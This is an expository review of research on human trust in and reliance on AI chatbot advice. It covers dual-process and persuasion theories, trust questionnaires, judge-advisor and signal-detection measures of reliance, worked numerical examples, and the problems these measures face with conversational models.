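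People did much better on a version of the problem in which a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents together and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel. The method is the same, but no obvious answer comes to mind, so people have to work out that the bagel costs 12 cents. This comparison is the part of Frederick's paper most relevant to chatbots. A chatbot gives a plausible answer to a hard question at once, so a problem the user would have had to work through now comes with an answer to accept or question. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people problems adapted from the test and access to a chatbot, and they propose treating AI as a third system.

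### Length, fluency and source labels

Interface researchers also borrow two models of persuasion from social psychology. Both describe how people judge a message when they don't examine its arguments closely.

Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed the elaboration likelihood model, which they set out in full in 1986. "Elaboration" means thinking about the arguments in a message. People who are both motivated and able to do this tend to take the central route, where their opinion depends on how good the arguments are. People who lack the motivation or ability tend to take the peripheral route, where simple cues such as an attractive speaker have more influence. The two routes are the ends of a continuum.

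In a 1981 experiment with Rachel Goldman, Petty and Cacioppo told students that their university might introduce a demanding final exam. Some heard that it could start the next year, and others that it would not start for ten years. Students who might have to take the exam were persuaded mainly by strong arguments. The others were swayed more by whether the proposal came from an expert commission or a high-school class. In a later experiment by Petty and Cacioppo, uninvolved students agreed more with nine arguments than with three, even when all the arguments were weak. Additional weak arguments did not make involved students agree more.

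Shelly Chaiken's 1980 heuristic-systematic model distinguishes systematic processing, in which people examine the content of a message, from heuristic processing, in which they apply a rule learned from experience, such as "experts are usually right" or "a long answer is a thorough one". Chaiken and her colleagues later added that people keep thinking only until they feel confident enough for the purpose at hand. If a rule gives them that confidence, they stop examining the message early.

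The two models explain the appeal of a chatbot answer in slightly different ways. A reply about a drug interaction might run to six paragraphs, read smoothly and name a hospital as its source. In Petty and Cacioppo's model, all three features are cues, and they matter most to a reader who lacks the time or knowledge to assess the pharmacology. In Chaiken's model, each feature triggers a rule: length suggests thoroughness, easy reading suggests truth, and hospitals know about drugs. If the hospital's name alone makes the reader confident enough, she may stop before she reaches a mistake in the fourth paragraph. The rule about hospitals is sensible, but it helps her only if the hospital's page supports what the chatbot wrote.

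The models also differ on whether effort protects people from bias. In Chaiken's model, both kinds of processing can happen at once, and a rule can bias a careful reading. Chaiken and Durairaj Maheswaran showed this in 1994 with descriptions of a telephone answering machine. When the description was ambiguous and the decision seemed important, readers thought hard about the machine's features but interpreted those features more favourably if they believed the text came from a respected consumer magazine. The hospital's name might likewise influence how a patient interprets an ambiguous chatbot answer, even if the patient studies it closely.

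In both models, ability matters as well as motivation. Telling a patient that the decision is serious may make her want to examine the answer, but it won't give her the knowledge of pharmacology she needs to evaluate it. Most of this evidence comes from students who read or heard messages attributed to people and institutions, so researchers who apply it to chatbots assume that the same cues work there too.

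### Predictions for AI advice

Together these theories yield several predictions about when people will check an AI's answer.

If dual-process theories are right, people should check less when they are short of time or have something else to keep in mind. The best support comes from experiments on belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Evans and Stanovich report that participants accepted an invalid argument with a believable conclusion (some addictive things are not cigarettes) 71% of the time, but a valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion (some vitamin tablets are not nutritional) only 56% of the time. When other experimenters imposed a deadline or a memory task, participants reasoned less accurately and showed more belief bias. If the pressure had simply made people guess, belief would have had less influence too.

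A hurried chatbot user should therefore be most likely to miss an error that agrees with what she already believes. But the effect may be modest. *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (De Neys, 2023) cites a large study in which limiting deliberation lowered accuracy across many classic reasoning problems from 62% to 52%.

Higher stakes should increase checking, because they give people a reason to make the effort. A high need for cognition, which Shaw and Nave describe as a stable tendency to engage in and enjoy effortful thinking, should also increase it. Stanovich separates such dispositions from cognitive ability. In his model, a disposition affects whether someone starts to question an intuitive answer, and ability affects whether they can hold the alternative in mind long enough to work it through. So a user who likes hard thinking may check many answers and still miss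 the errors.

The most distinctive prediction of dual-process theories is that checking depends on some sign of conflict, such as an answer that contradicts something the user remembers or a second chatbot that disagrees with the first. Without such a sign, extra time and higher stakes should help much less. Even with more time to think, Bean and colleagues' participant who was told to lie down in a dark room would have seen nothing wrong with the advice unless they had some idea that a sudden, severe headache can mean a bleed. Cognitive forcing functions, such as making users commit to their own answer before they see the AI's, are partly a way to help users notice conflicts they would otherwise miss.

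### Do Lee and See's three processes fit?

Lee and See's analytic process is close to System 2. They describe it as demanding and suspect that theories based on it overstate how much people calculate. The affective process mostly belongs with System 1. Evans (2008) left emotion out of his table of the two systems' features but noted that it would clearly go under System 1.

Dual-process theories and Lee and See's model are harder to reconcile on the direction of influence. In the default-interventionist account, reflection can correct an intuition, whereas in Lee and See's model feeling affects analysis more than analysis affects feeling. A nurse who likes a chatbot's manner, for example, may look for reasons to accept its advice instead of questioning her favorable impression. Dual-process theorists do allow for this, since De Neys includes the search for justifications among the functions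 of deliberation, but the simple picture of System 2 as a corrector leaves it out. Emotion can also prompt analysis. Lee and See note that it redirects attention, so unease about an answer may lead someone to check it.

The analogical process doesn't clearly belong to either side of the dual-process distinction. Lee and See compare it to following procedures, in which a person recognises a type of situation and applies the matching rule. A user might instantly feel that an app with a hospital's logo is safe. Or she might reason that hospitals review their apps, so this one, being a hospital's, is probably sound. Both are judgments by category, but only the second takes working memory. Calling a judgment "rule-based" therefore doesn't settle which type of process produced it, because, as Evans has pointed out, automatic processes can follow rules too.

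The distinction matters in practice because trust based on a category can collapse when the category no longer applies. Lee and See cite a study in which trust fell substantially after binding contracts between people were removed. Researchers could explain such a collapse with a two-system model, but the model would not lead them to look for one.

### The critics

Keren and Schul (2009) argued that two-system theories lack conceptual clarity, depend on questionable methods and have too little evidence. Their main objection was that the features theorists list for each system do not reliably occur together. Melnikoff and Bargh (2018) go further in *The Insidious Number Two* and want psychologists to abandon the typology. They consider four features that supposedly separate the two types of processing: whether a process is conscious, efficient, intentional and controllable. They argue that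 nobody has shown that these features correlate, that there are good reasons to think they do not, and that the features are themselves incoherent.

Suppose a person working through a long list of chatbot suggestions clicks "accept" on the fortieth. Her click seems to combine features of both systems. She means to click and could stop herself, as in System 2, but she makes almost no effort and is barely aware of the decision, as in System 1. If many everyday judgments are mixed in this way, assigning them to one system or the other explains little.

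Evans and Stanovich concede much of this, agreeing that theorists have produced too many labels and that many of the listed features are vague. Critics had also argued that, of the 64 ways six two-way features can combine, a dual-process theory must allow only two. Evans and Stanovich regard this demand for perfect alignment as a straw man. They reply that a theory needs just one feature that truly divides the two types, and that the others need only be correlates. They choose dependence on working memory as the dividing feature.

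Melnikoff and Bargh object to this defence, arguing that a theory whose defining feature need not go with speed, effort, awareness or error cannot predict anything. They also quote several passages in which the theory's defenders still describe intuition as fast and reflection as slow.

Melnikoff and Bargh overstate the first point. If reflection needs working memory, a memory task should impair it and leave intuition largely intact, and the experiments on belief bias support that prediction. But their criticism does apply to interface research, which often treats quick acceptance as a sign of System 1. Time spent reading is weak evidence about how carefully a person judged an answer. A pharmacist may accept correct advice in three seconds because she recognises it, while someone else may spend a minute looking for reasons to believe bad advice.

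### What makes people start to deliberate?

De Neys also argues that the traditional account is circular. It holds that System 2 steps in when its answer conflicts with the intuitive one, but to notice that conflict, a person would already need the System 2 answer and so would already be deliberating.

His solution is that people often have the right answer as an intuition too. Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which participants answer a problem twice. They first answer under a tight deadline, often while holding something else in memory, and then again with as much time as they like. Most of the people who end up right were right the first time, which would be unlikely if deliberation normally corrected intuition. Other experiments show that people who give the wrong answer often take longer and feel less confident than they do on similar problems with no misleading cue. They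 seem to sense that something is wrong but don't act on it.

This evidence is limited because experimenters cannot be certain that a deadline prevents all deliberation, and some apparently logical intuitions may be responses to surface features that happen to accompany valid arguments. De Neys thinks people acquire these intuitions through practice but acknowledges little direct evidence for this.

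He proposes that people start to deliberate when two intuitions are close in strength. If I₁ and I₂ are their strengths on a scale from 0 to 1, uncertainty is

U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|

and deliberation starts when U passes some threshold. De Neys did not design the model for AI advice, but it extends easily if a reader's impression that the chatbot is right counts as one of the intuitions. Suppose that impression has a strength of 0.8 and the threshold is 0.7. A tenant with a vague memory (0.3) of posting her notice on time has an uncertainty of 0.5 and accepts the answer. If her memory were stronger (0.6), uncertainty would be 0.8 and she would stop to think. A tenant with no memory of it has only one intuition, so her uncertainty is just 0.2.

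In this model, someone can have the right hunch and still not check the chatbot's answer, because the answer is much more convincing than the hunch. Teaching people more about a subject could then help more than urging them to think harder, since knowledge would give them a stronger intuition to weigh against a wrong answer. De Neys makes a similar suggestion about training people to reason.

The formula is a first sketch. It gives two very faint intuitions the same uncertainty as two very strong ones, which De Neys thinks is probably an oversimplification. *The dual-system approach is a useful heuristic*, a commentary on his paper, objects that such accommodations make the framework less parsimonious and harder to falsify, and concludes that researchers have to test which features a process has.

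### One trade-off instead of two systems

*Only One?* (2013), a commentary on Evans and Stanovich, argues that their default-interventionist model closely resembles the single-process model they reject. Single-process theorists think that intuition and deliberation differ only in degree. To explain when people think more, they can draw on research on mental effort, in which people weigh the drawbacks of effort against its likely benefits.

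As in Moray's argument about monitoring, a person then checks a chatbot's answer when

p × q × L > C

where p is how likely she thinks the answer is to be wrong, q is the chance that a check would reveal the error in time, L is what following a wrong answer would cost her, and C is the cost of checking. Suppose the tenant thinks there is a 10% chance that the chatbot is wrong, rereading the lease would reveal an error half the time, and a mistake would cost her $600. A check is then worth 0.1 × 0.5 × $600, or $30. She should reread the lease if that costs her less than $30 worth of time and trouble, but she should not pay a lawyer $200 for the same chance of finding the error.

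This account makes most of the same predictions. Time pressure and mental load raise C, a high need for cognition lowers it, higher stakes raise L, and a sign of conflict raises p. The account also explains why laypeople may sensibly leave medical answers unchecked, since q is low for someone who would not recognise an error. Because both theories predict that people check less when they are in a hurry, that finding does not favour either one.

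A better test would make checking easier without giving any new sign of error, for example by adding a button that opens the lease at the relevant clause. If people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, they should check more answers, including ones that seem fine to them. If they deliberate only after noticing a conflict, the button should make little difference to those answers, because people with no doubts wouldn't consider how much effort checking takes. The result would help designers choose between easier checks and clearer signs of doubt. Researchers have since varied the effort needed to check an AI's answers in experiments with mazes.

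Researchers could also tell users that one answer in five is wrong, hold constant the effort a check takes and the penalty for an error, and vary only how polished the answers are. Users would probably check polished answers less, but that alone would fit both theories, since polish may make an error seem less likely. Researchers would therefore have to ask users how likely they thought each answer was to be wrong. If users checked polished answers less often than their own estimates justified, a simple trade-off could not explain it.

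Even these tests might not clearly favor one theory. De Neys suggests that the effort of deliberating, and the other tasks a person could be doing instead, may affect uncertainty in his model. If so, making answers easier to check could prompt more deliberation in his model too. Supporters of a single-process theory also still have to answer his original question of what makes a person look beyond an answer that already seems right.

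## How can anyone tell whether trust is calibrated?

Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's capability, so researchers have to measure both. Capability is easier to measure in an experiment, because the researchers choose the questions and know the answers. They can measure trust by asking people about it or by watching what people do, but the two methods often give different results.

### Asking people

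Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) developed the best-known questionnaire in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, which became a journal article in 2000. They grouped words that people associate with trust in machines and derived 12 statements from the groups, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am confident in the system". Respondents rate each statement, and their ratings are scored on a single scale from distrust to trust.

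The scale has known weaknesses. Expert reviewers for George Mason University's database of rating scales note that the original participants judged single words, and that it is unclear whether anyone tested the final statements. *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, by Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, found that the scale is skewed toward positive ratings. The skew may do little harm when researchers compare two groups, since it affects both, but it matters when they want to know whether trust is too high. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025) warns that researchers can easily undo a scale's validation by altering it.

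Questionnaire scores also don't correspond naturally to levels of capability. Nobody can say whether 5 out of 7 is the right amount of trust in a chatbot that gets 80% of its answers right. Wischnewski and colleagues accept a looser test, such as whether people trust a highly reliable system more than an unreliable one. Someone who rates their trust in the reliable system at 7 and the unreliable one at 6 would pass, even if the right score for both were 3.

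Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, avoided this problem by asking for ratings from 0 to 100. They showed 418 UK adults 15 photographs of skin lesions, each with a model's melanoma score, a score for how reliable the prediction was likely to be, and a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction. After each case, participants rated their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its probable accuracy. Trust correlated at .93 with trustworthiness and .87 with estimated accuracy, and the latter two correlated at .91 with each other, so participants probably took all three questions to mean "how likely is this to be right?"

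That makes the ratings easier to compare with the model's accuracy but suggests they miss part of what Lee and See mean by trust. A person may think a prediction is 70% likely to be right and still be unwilling to risk her health on it.

Ventura and colleagues also varied what people learned about the model beforehand. One group saw a confident and an unconfident prediction, and learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of the same lesion could change the prediction. Compared with seeing no examples, this disclosure changed the case-by-case ratings. It changed the gap between the ratings and the model's actual performance in only three of six analyses for trust and four of six for estimated accuracy. The six analyses used different benchmarks, such as the model's overall accuracy and its accuracy on the 15 cases a participant saw. After adjusting for prior differences between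 the groups, the researchers found no significant effect of disclosure on scores in a general trust questionnaire. Whether people saw good or bad examples also made no difference. Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases, but participants had little to learn from because they were never told the correct diagnoses.

The cases people saw seemed to matter more. They explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between trust and performance, but only 6% of the variation in trust itself. Ventura and colleagues infer that participants noticed differences in the quality of the predictions. But much of the 31% could arise even if nobody noticed any difference. Suppose everybody always gives a trust rating of 70. If the model is right on 65% of one group's cases and 90% of another's, the gaps are 5 and 20 points, and the cases explain all of the variation in the gap.

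Self-reports are also a poor guide to people's behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of their own reliance on an AI correlated only moderately (r = .425) with how often they followed its advice. The ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

### Watching what people do

The simplest behavioural measure is agreement, the share of a person's final answers that match the AI's. It overstates reliance because people often reach the same answer on their own. A pharmacist who already knows the right dose will agree with a chatbot that gives the same one, even if she ignores the chatbot.

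Many researchers therefore use the judge-advisor design, in which a person answers first, sees the advice and may then revise the answer. The "switch fraction" is how often people change their answer to the AI's. For numerical answers, the "weight of advice" is how far they move toward it:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Someone who guesses 100, sees advice of 200 and settles on 150 has given the advice a weight of 0.5.

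None of these measures depends on whether the advice was right. Rates of overreliance and underreliance do, but researchers define them differently. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found little agreement. Thirteen measured overreliance and only eight measured underreliance. When a person starts with a wrong answer, gets the same one from the AI and keeps it, some researchers count this as overreliance, while others exclude it because the advice changed nothing. Still others use "beneficial over-reliance" for switching from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, which most people would call appropriate. Comparing rates from different studies therefore requires checking their definitions first.

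### Three users

Even a clearly defined overreliance rate can mislead. Suppose an AI answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. A user who rejects an answer works alone and is right half the time.

User A accepts everything and scores 80. User B has read a warning that the AI makes mistakes, and accepts 60 right answers and 15 wrong ones. B gets half of the other 25 questions right, for a score of 60 + 12.5 = 72.5. User C accepts 76 right answers and 4 wrong ones, and also gets half of the other 20 questions right, for a score of 76 + 10 = 86.

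The warning lowered B's expected accuracy, although it helped by two common standards. B follows 15 wrong answers where A follows 20, so overreliance is lower, and B accepts 75% of the answers, which is close to the AI's capability of 80%. But B accepts three-quarters of both the right and the wrong answers, which is no better than choosing at random. Each rejection replaces an answer that has an 80% chance of being right with one that has a 50% chance, so 25 rejections lower B's expected accuracy by 7.5 points.

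As with the tax questions, B's trust may be well calibrated even though B can't tell which answers are wrong. A user in that position should accept every answer. C gains from rejecting answers because 16 of the 20 that C rejects are wrong.

### Hits and false alarms

Signal detection theory separates B's problem from A's. Here the hit rate is the share of right answers a user accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of wrong answers the user accepts. From these come a measure of discrimination, d′, and a measure of the user's general readiness to accept answers, called the criterion, c:

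d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. A d′ of 0 means the user can't tell right answers from wrong ones at all. A negative c means the user leans toward accepting answers, and a positive c means the user leans toward rejecting them.

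| | User A | User B | User C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 100% | 75% | 95% |
| False-alarm rate | 100% | 75% | 20% |
| d′ | undefined | 0 | 2.49 |
| c | undefined | −0.67 | −0.40 |
| Score | 80 | 72.5 | 86 |

User A's values are undefined because z is infinite at 100%. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) uses a common fix, which replaces a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5) ÷ n, where n is the number of trials. Applying this separately to the 80 right and 20 wrong answers gives User A a d′ of about 0.54, although User A has shown no discrimination. Small positive values can therefore be misleading when a study tests few wrong answers.

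Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two ratios for the judge-advisor design:

relative AI reliance = cases where the person was wrong, the AI was right and the person switched ÷ all cases where the person was wrong and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = cases where the person was right, the AI was wrong and the person did not switch ÷ all cases where the person was right and the AI was wrong

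Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance leave out cases where the person and the AI agree from the start, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment. For cases of disagreement, relative AI reliance is a hit rate, and 1 minus relative self-reliance is the matching false-alarm rate.

Calculating d′ from the ratios can change how a result is interpreted. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. Among those who saw the AI's advice without explanations, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%. The researchers took the high self-reliance as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice, but participants followed 28.1% of the wrong advice, almost the same as the 29.6% of right advice. They mostly kept their first answer whether or not it was right, which gives a d′ of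 about 0.04. The figures for the physicians who took advice from an LLM imply a d′ of about 0.74.

The ratios also help show when a design has only made people more or less willing to accept advice. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations with examples raised relative AI reliance but lowered relative self-reliance, as would happen if people accepted more advice whether or not it was correct.

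A single combined score can hide whether people are able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice. If an AI is right more often than not, people can raise the score just by accepting more of its advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised one such score, "appropriate reliance", by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The study found no evidence that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

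#### Reluctant advice-takers

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied signal detection theory to ten datasets, with more than 41,000 judgments on topics such as skin cancer, deepfakes and news headlines. When the AI disagreed with people, they adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and kept their own 80% of the time if it was wrong. Those averages imply a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63, meaning that people were slightly able to tell right advice from wrong and had a strong tendency to reject advice, though the AI was right 77% of the time.

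Berger and colleagues calculate the accuracy of a person with an AI adviser as

accuracy = pₕpₐ + pₕ(1 − pₐ)(1 − F) + (1 − pₕ)pₐH

where pₕ is the person's accuracy alone, pₐ is the AI's, H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate. The three terms cover cases where both are right, where the person rightly resists the AI, and where the person rightly gives way. The formula assumes that the person's errors are independent of the AI's.

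A person who is right 60% of the time alone and an AI that is right 80% of the time would together be right about 68% of the time, given the average rates from the ten datasets. If the person instead accepted 90% of all opposing advice, right or wrong, they would together be right 78% of the time. In this case, telling the person to be more sceptical would lower their joint accuracy.

But these figures may not describe ordinary chatbot use. Someone who has just committed to an answer has a reason to defend it, and asking for an answer first is itself a cognitive forcing function. Twenty of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review asked for an answer first. Berger and colleagues also had a second person, who had not seen the AI's advice, settle such disagreements. That person sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right, twice as often as people who had to give up their own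 answer. Most chatbot users ask before they have an answer to defend, so judge-advisor experiments may understate how often they accept what they read.

### Two kinds of loss

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, measure mistakes by what they cost. They compare a person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's own answer and the AI's, and follows whichever is more likely to be right. They then divide the person's shortfall into two parts:

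reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) ÷ Δ

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − S) ÷ Δ

R is the ideal score and S is the person's actual score. Rᵐ is the best possible score for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as this person does. Δ is the ideal score minus the score from always following the AI or never following it, whichever is higher. Reliance loss comes from following the AI at the wrong rate, and discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong cases.

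The same idea applies to the three users. For simplicity, this example counts every answer, whereas Guo and colleagues count only cases where the person and the AI disagree. An ideal user would accept all 80 right answers and get half of the other 20 questions right, for a score of 90. A user who always accepts would score 80, so Δ is 10. User A has a reliance loss of 1 and no discrimination loss. B accepts 75 answers, and the best possible score at that rate is 87.5, so B has a reliance loss of only 0.25 but a discrimination loss of 1.5. C accepts answers at the ideal rate, so C has no reliance loss but has a discrimination loss of 0.4.

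By this measure, the warning brought B's acceptance rate closer to the ideal but led B to choose poorly which answers to reject. User A has zero discrimination loss only because A never tries to choose which answers to accept, so the zero is not evidence of skill.

The ideal score may also be impossible to reach. As Schemmer and colleagues point out, nobody can detect random errors, and if all errors are random, people should follow whoever is right more often. People could score 90 only if something about each wrong answer showed that it was wrong. Guo and colleagues therefore repeated their calculations with a more cautious version of the ideal and reached the same conclusions.

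In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. The researchers suspected that explanations had made participants rely on the AI too much. A reanalysis found that participants did follow it too often, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so trusting the AI less overall would have gained them almost nothing.

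In another of the experiments, by Lai and Tan, the AI detected fake hotel reviews so much better than people that even an ideal decision-maker could barely improve on always following it. Such an experiment can show whether people defer to a more accurate AI, but it reveals little about whether they can spot the AI's errors.

### When half the answers are wrong

Researchers often make an AI seem less accurate than it is so that they can collect more cases where its advice is wrong. The AI in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment was 86% accurate, but they chose reviews so that half of the advice each participant saw was wrong. If 200 people each judge 16 answers from a system that errs 2% of the time, the study will include only about 64 wrong answers. If half the answers are wrong, it will include 1,600.

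But it makes calibration hard to define. Participants in that experiment did not learn the AI's accuracy. Someone who correctly trusted it as an 86% accurate system would still have badly misjudged the advice she was about to receive.

The error rate can also change which behaviour is best. Suppose the three users keep the same hit and false-alarm rates while the AI's accuracy changes:

| AI's accuracy | User A's score | User B's score | User C's score |
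|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 68.75 |
| 80% | 80 | 72.5 | 86 |
| 98% | 98 | 86 | 96.35 |

When half the answers are wrong, B's random rejections cost nothing. A researcher would see that the warning reduced overreliance without lowering accuracy, and might recommend it for everyday use. With an AI that is right 98% of the time, the same behaviour costs 12 points. Even C, who discriminates well, does worse than A once the AI's accuracy passes about 94%, because most of the answers C rejects are then right. (The scores treat all errors as equally bad. If one wrong answer could kill someone, C's caution might still be worth the cost.)

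The users' rates would probably change too. The flight-simulation experiments showed that people miss more failures when a machine seldom fails. If participants notice the errors in a study where every second answer is wrong, they may become more vigilant than they would be at home. But Schemmer and colleagues paid only 12 cents for each correct judgment, and people may check more carefully when their own health or money is at stake. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

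An experiment with a 50% error rate can still show that one design helps people discriminate better than another under the same conditions, but not how often people overrely in daily life or whether a warning would do more good than harm there. Other evidence doesn't show this either. Wischnewski and colleagues found no field studies among the 96 papers they reviewed. In Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 of the 22 experiments used novices, and seven simulated the AI.

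### Measuring reliance on a chatbot

Nearly all these measures assume that a person accepts or rejects one answer that is either right or wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) explains why this assumption often fails for LLMs. A user may keep half a reply, rewrite a quarter and ask about the rest, and an earlier reply may have shaped her question. Many requests, such as those for career advice, have no agreed right answer.

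They suggest recording traces of behaviour, such as whether users click on sources, ask follow-up questions or copy text. Another trace is edit distance, the number of small changes needed to turn the chatbot's text into the user's final version. But a nurse's tiny edit from "20 mg" to "10 mg" may save a life, and a student may rewrite every sentence of an essay in his own style without correcting its false claim. When no search is recorded, that is also hard to interpret, since the user may have already known the answer or looked it up on her phone.

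They also propose judging reliance by outcomes. A user would count as overrelying if she followed the chatbot's advice and did not get the result she wanted. This would work for requests without a right answer, but it doesn't separate judgment from luck. Someone who follows sound advice about a job interview may still lose the job to a better candidate.

Ibrahim and colleagues also propose planting known errors in a chatbot's replies and comparing how often users rely on the correct and incorrect material. This comes closest to measuring hits and false alarms. Researchers can keep the errors as rare as they are in ordinary use if they recruit enough people. They would also need to count the true statements that users reject. Otherwise, someone who deletes the planted error along with five true sentences would look like a careful reader.

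## What changes when the machine holds a conversation?

The automatic pump in Muir and Moray's milk plant did one job, and operators could see when it failed. Lee and Moray's equation and Guo and Yang's counting model both depend on conditions like these, but chatbots seldom meet them.

| | Automatic pump | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Job | Moves milk | Answers whatever the user types |
| Reliability | Roughly stable until a part fails | Varies with the topic and the wording, and changes when the developer changes the model |
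| Failures | Show up in the plant's readings | Often read just like correct answers |
| Feedback | Arrives within the trial | May arrive weeks later or never |

Hidden failures are the biggest problem for these models. A user who misses an error counts the answer as a success, so her trust may rise when it should fall.

Developers also replace the model behind a chat window, sometimes without visibly changing the interface. Suppose a user has seen 90 right answers out of 100, and the new model is right only 60% of the time. After 20 more questions, 12 of them answered correctly, her running total is 102 out of 120, or 85%. If she judges the new model by that total, she overestimates its accuracy by 25 percentage points, even though she noticed every error.

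The user also affects how good the answer is. In Bean and colleagues' headache scenario, GPT-4o gave the right advice to the participant who mentioned that the pain came on suddenly. A nurse who knows which symptoms to report might therefore get better answers than a patient from the same chatbot, and the two could give different estimates of its accuracy and both be right. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) adds that answers from assistants that search the web vary with how users frame a query and what they already believe.

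This makes it hard to tell whether the user or the system caused a bad answer. *CRiDiT* (2026) describes a testbed that tracks trust while people use an AI system. Participants sometimes typed malformed prompts, which the system did not flag, and the testbed recorded the poorer answers as system failures. Ordinary users could easily blame the system too, and trust it less when they only needed to rewrite the question.

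Some requests have no right answer. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that calibration suits "small-world" problems, in which people know the options and the possible outcomes. They imagine a hiker who reaches a fork in the trail in fog, with a storm coming. An AI tool correctly recommends the left path as the shorter one. She takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and injures her head. She was right to trust the tool's distances, but perhaps she should have turned back or waited for the fog to clear. Benk and Sokol also note that an AI can change what a user wants, which changes the standard for judging its advice.

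They accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems, and much chatbot use involves such problems, like finding a dose or a deadline. Even an open question usually contains claims that someone could check. A person who asks whether to move to another city can look up the rents, even though she cannot mark the recommendation right or wrong. Similarly, participants in the *CRiDiT* tests tolerated incomplete answers to open-ended tasks but were much stricter about calculations and sources.

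### One level of trust for many tasks

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot 40 easy questions and 10 hard ones about renting. It gets 38 of the easy ones right (95%) and 4 of the hard ones (40%), for a total of 42 out of 50, or 84%. If she expects every answer to be right 84% of the time, her trust is correct on average, but it is 11 points too low for the easy questions and 44 points too high for the hard ones. In Lee and See's terms, her trust has low functional specificity, because she has one level of trust for the whole chatbot.

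Now suppose she would get 60% of either kind right by herself. If she expects the machine to be right 84% of the time, she accepts every answer and gets 42 right. If a few bad experiences cut her trust to 50%, she does all the work herself and gets 30 right. She would do best to accept the easy answers and work out the hard ones herself, which would get her 38 + 6 = 44, but no single level of trust leads her to do that.

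Experience may not teach her the difference either. She might notice both errors on the easy questions but only one of the six on the hard ones, because she knows less about those topics. The chatbot would then seem to her to be right 95% of the time on easy questions and 90% on hard ones, a gap of 5 points when the real gap is 55.

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, tested how people's beliefs about an assistant's accuracy carry over between tasks. They had 240 people work with a simulated assistant on grammar, travel planning and questions about images, and used prewritten outputs to fix its accuracy on each task. Participants who rated its accuracy 10 points higher at the end of one task rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Within a task, their beliefs moved in the right direction but at only about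 half the rate that Bayes' rule prescribes. These beliefs better predicted whether people accepted the assistant's output than did their confidence in themselves.

Biswas and colleagues expected rational users to start afresh with each task. That seems too strict, since correcting grammar well is some evidence that a system is well made, and a sensible person might carry a little trust over to the next task. Updating trust slowly is harder to defend, because a user who starts a new task with too much trust will keep much of it for a while, even if she sees the errors.

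In the milk plant, distrust of one component did not spread to other, independent components, but these were separate objects that an operator could judge individually. A chatbot gives grammar advice and travel plans in the same window and the same prose, so the user has much less basis for trusting one more than the other.

### Extending Lee and See's model

Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, adapted Lee and See's model to hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that LLMs produce. Between December 2024 and January 2025 they surveyed 192 people online, recruited through their university, LinkedIn and email. Of these, 65% were in Germany and 29% in Switzerland. Five people had never used an LLM and answered only a question about why they hadn't. The other 187 received 4 multiple-choice and 11 open questions about their experience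 with ChatGPT. One researcher sorted the answers into categories and another checked them.

Sixty-eight percent of respondents said they had come across hallucinations. Asked how this affected their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a small loss and 31% a large one. Thirty-eight percent said they always verified ChatGPT's output, 51% said it depended on the situation, and 11% said they never did.

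Ryser and colleagues turned this into a diagram with three states: overtrust, calibrated trust and "undertrust", which Lee and See call distrust. Arrows show how factors may move a user between them. The factors fall into four groups from an earlier review: technical, human, contextual and "axiological", or value-related. Contextual factors include perceived risk and the stakes of the decision, and human factors include expectations, past experience and knowledge of the subject.

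They add a human factor of their own, intuition, which they identify with Kahneman's System 1. In their account, a quick feeling that an answer is odd can prompt the slower analysis of System 2. They also repeat Kahneman's warning that intuition can give people unwarranted confidence in a wrong answer.

A second diagram uses a loop from the communication researcher Bernd Blöbaum to show how trust changes over time. A user with a goal decides whether to trust the system, acts on that decision and evaluates the result, which affects the next decision.

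The evidence for intuition is limited. Only 5% of the people who had come across hallucinations (about six people) said they detected them by intuition or common sense, though others mentioned gut feeling when they explained how they decided what to check. Ryser and colleagues also say that each turn of the loop increases a user's understanding of AI, but a one-time survey cannot show this.

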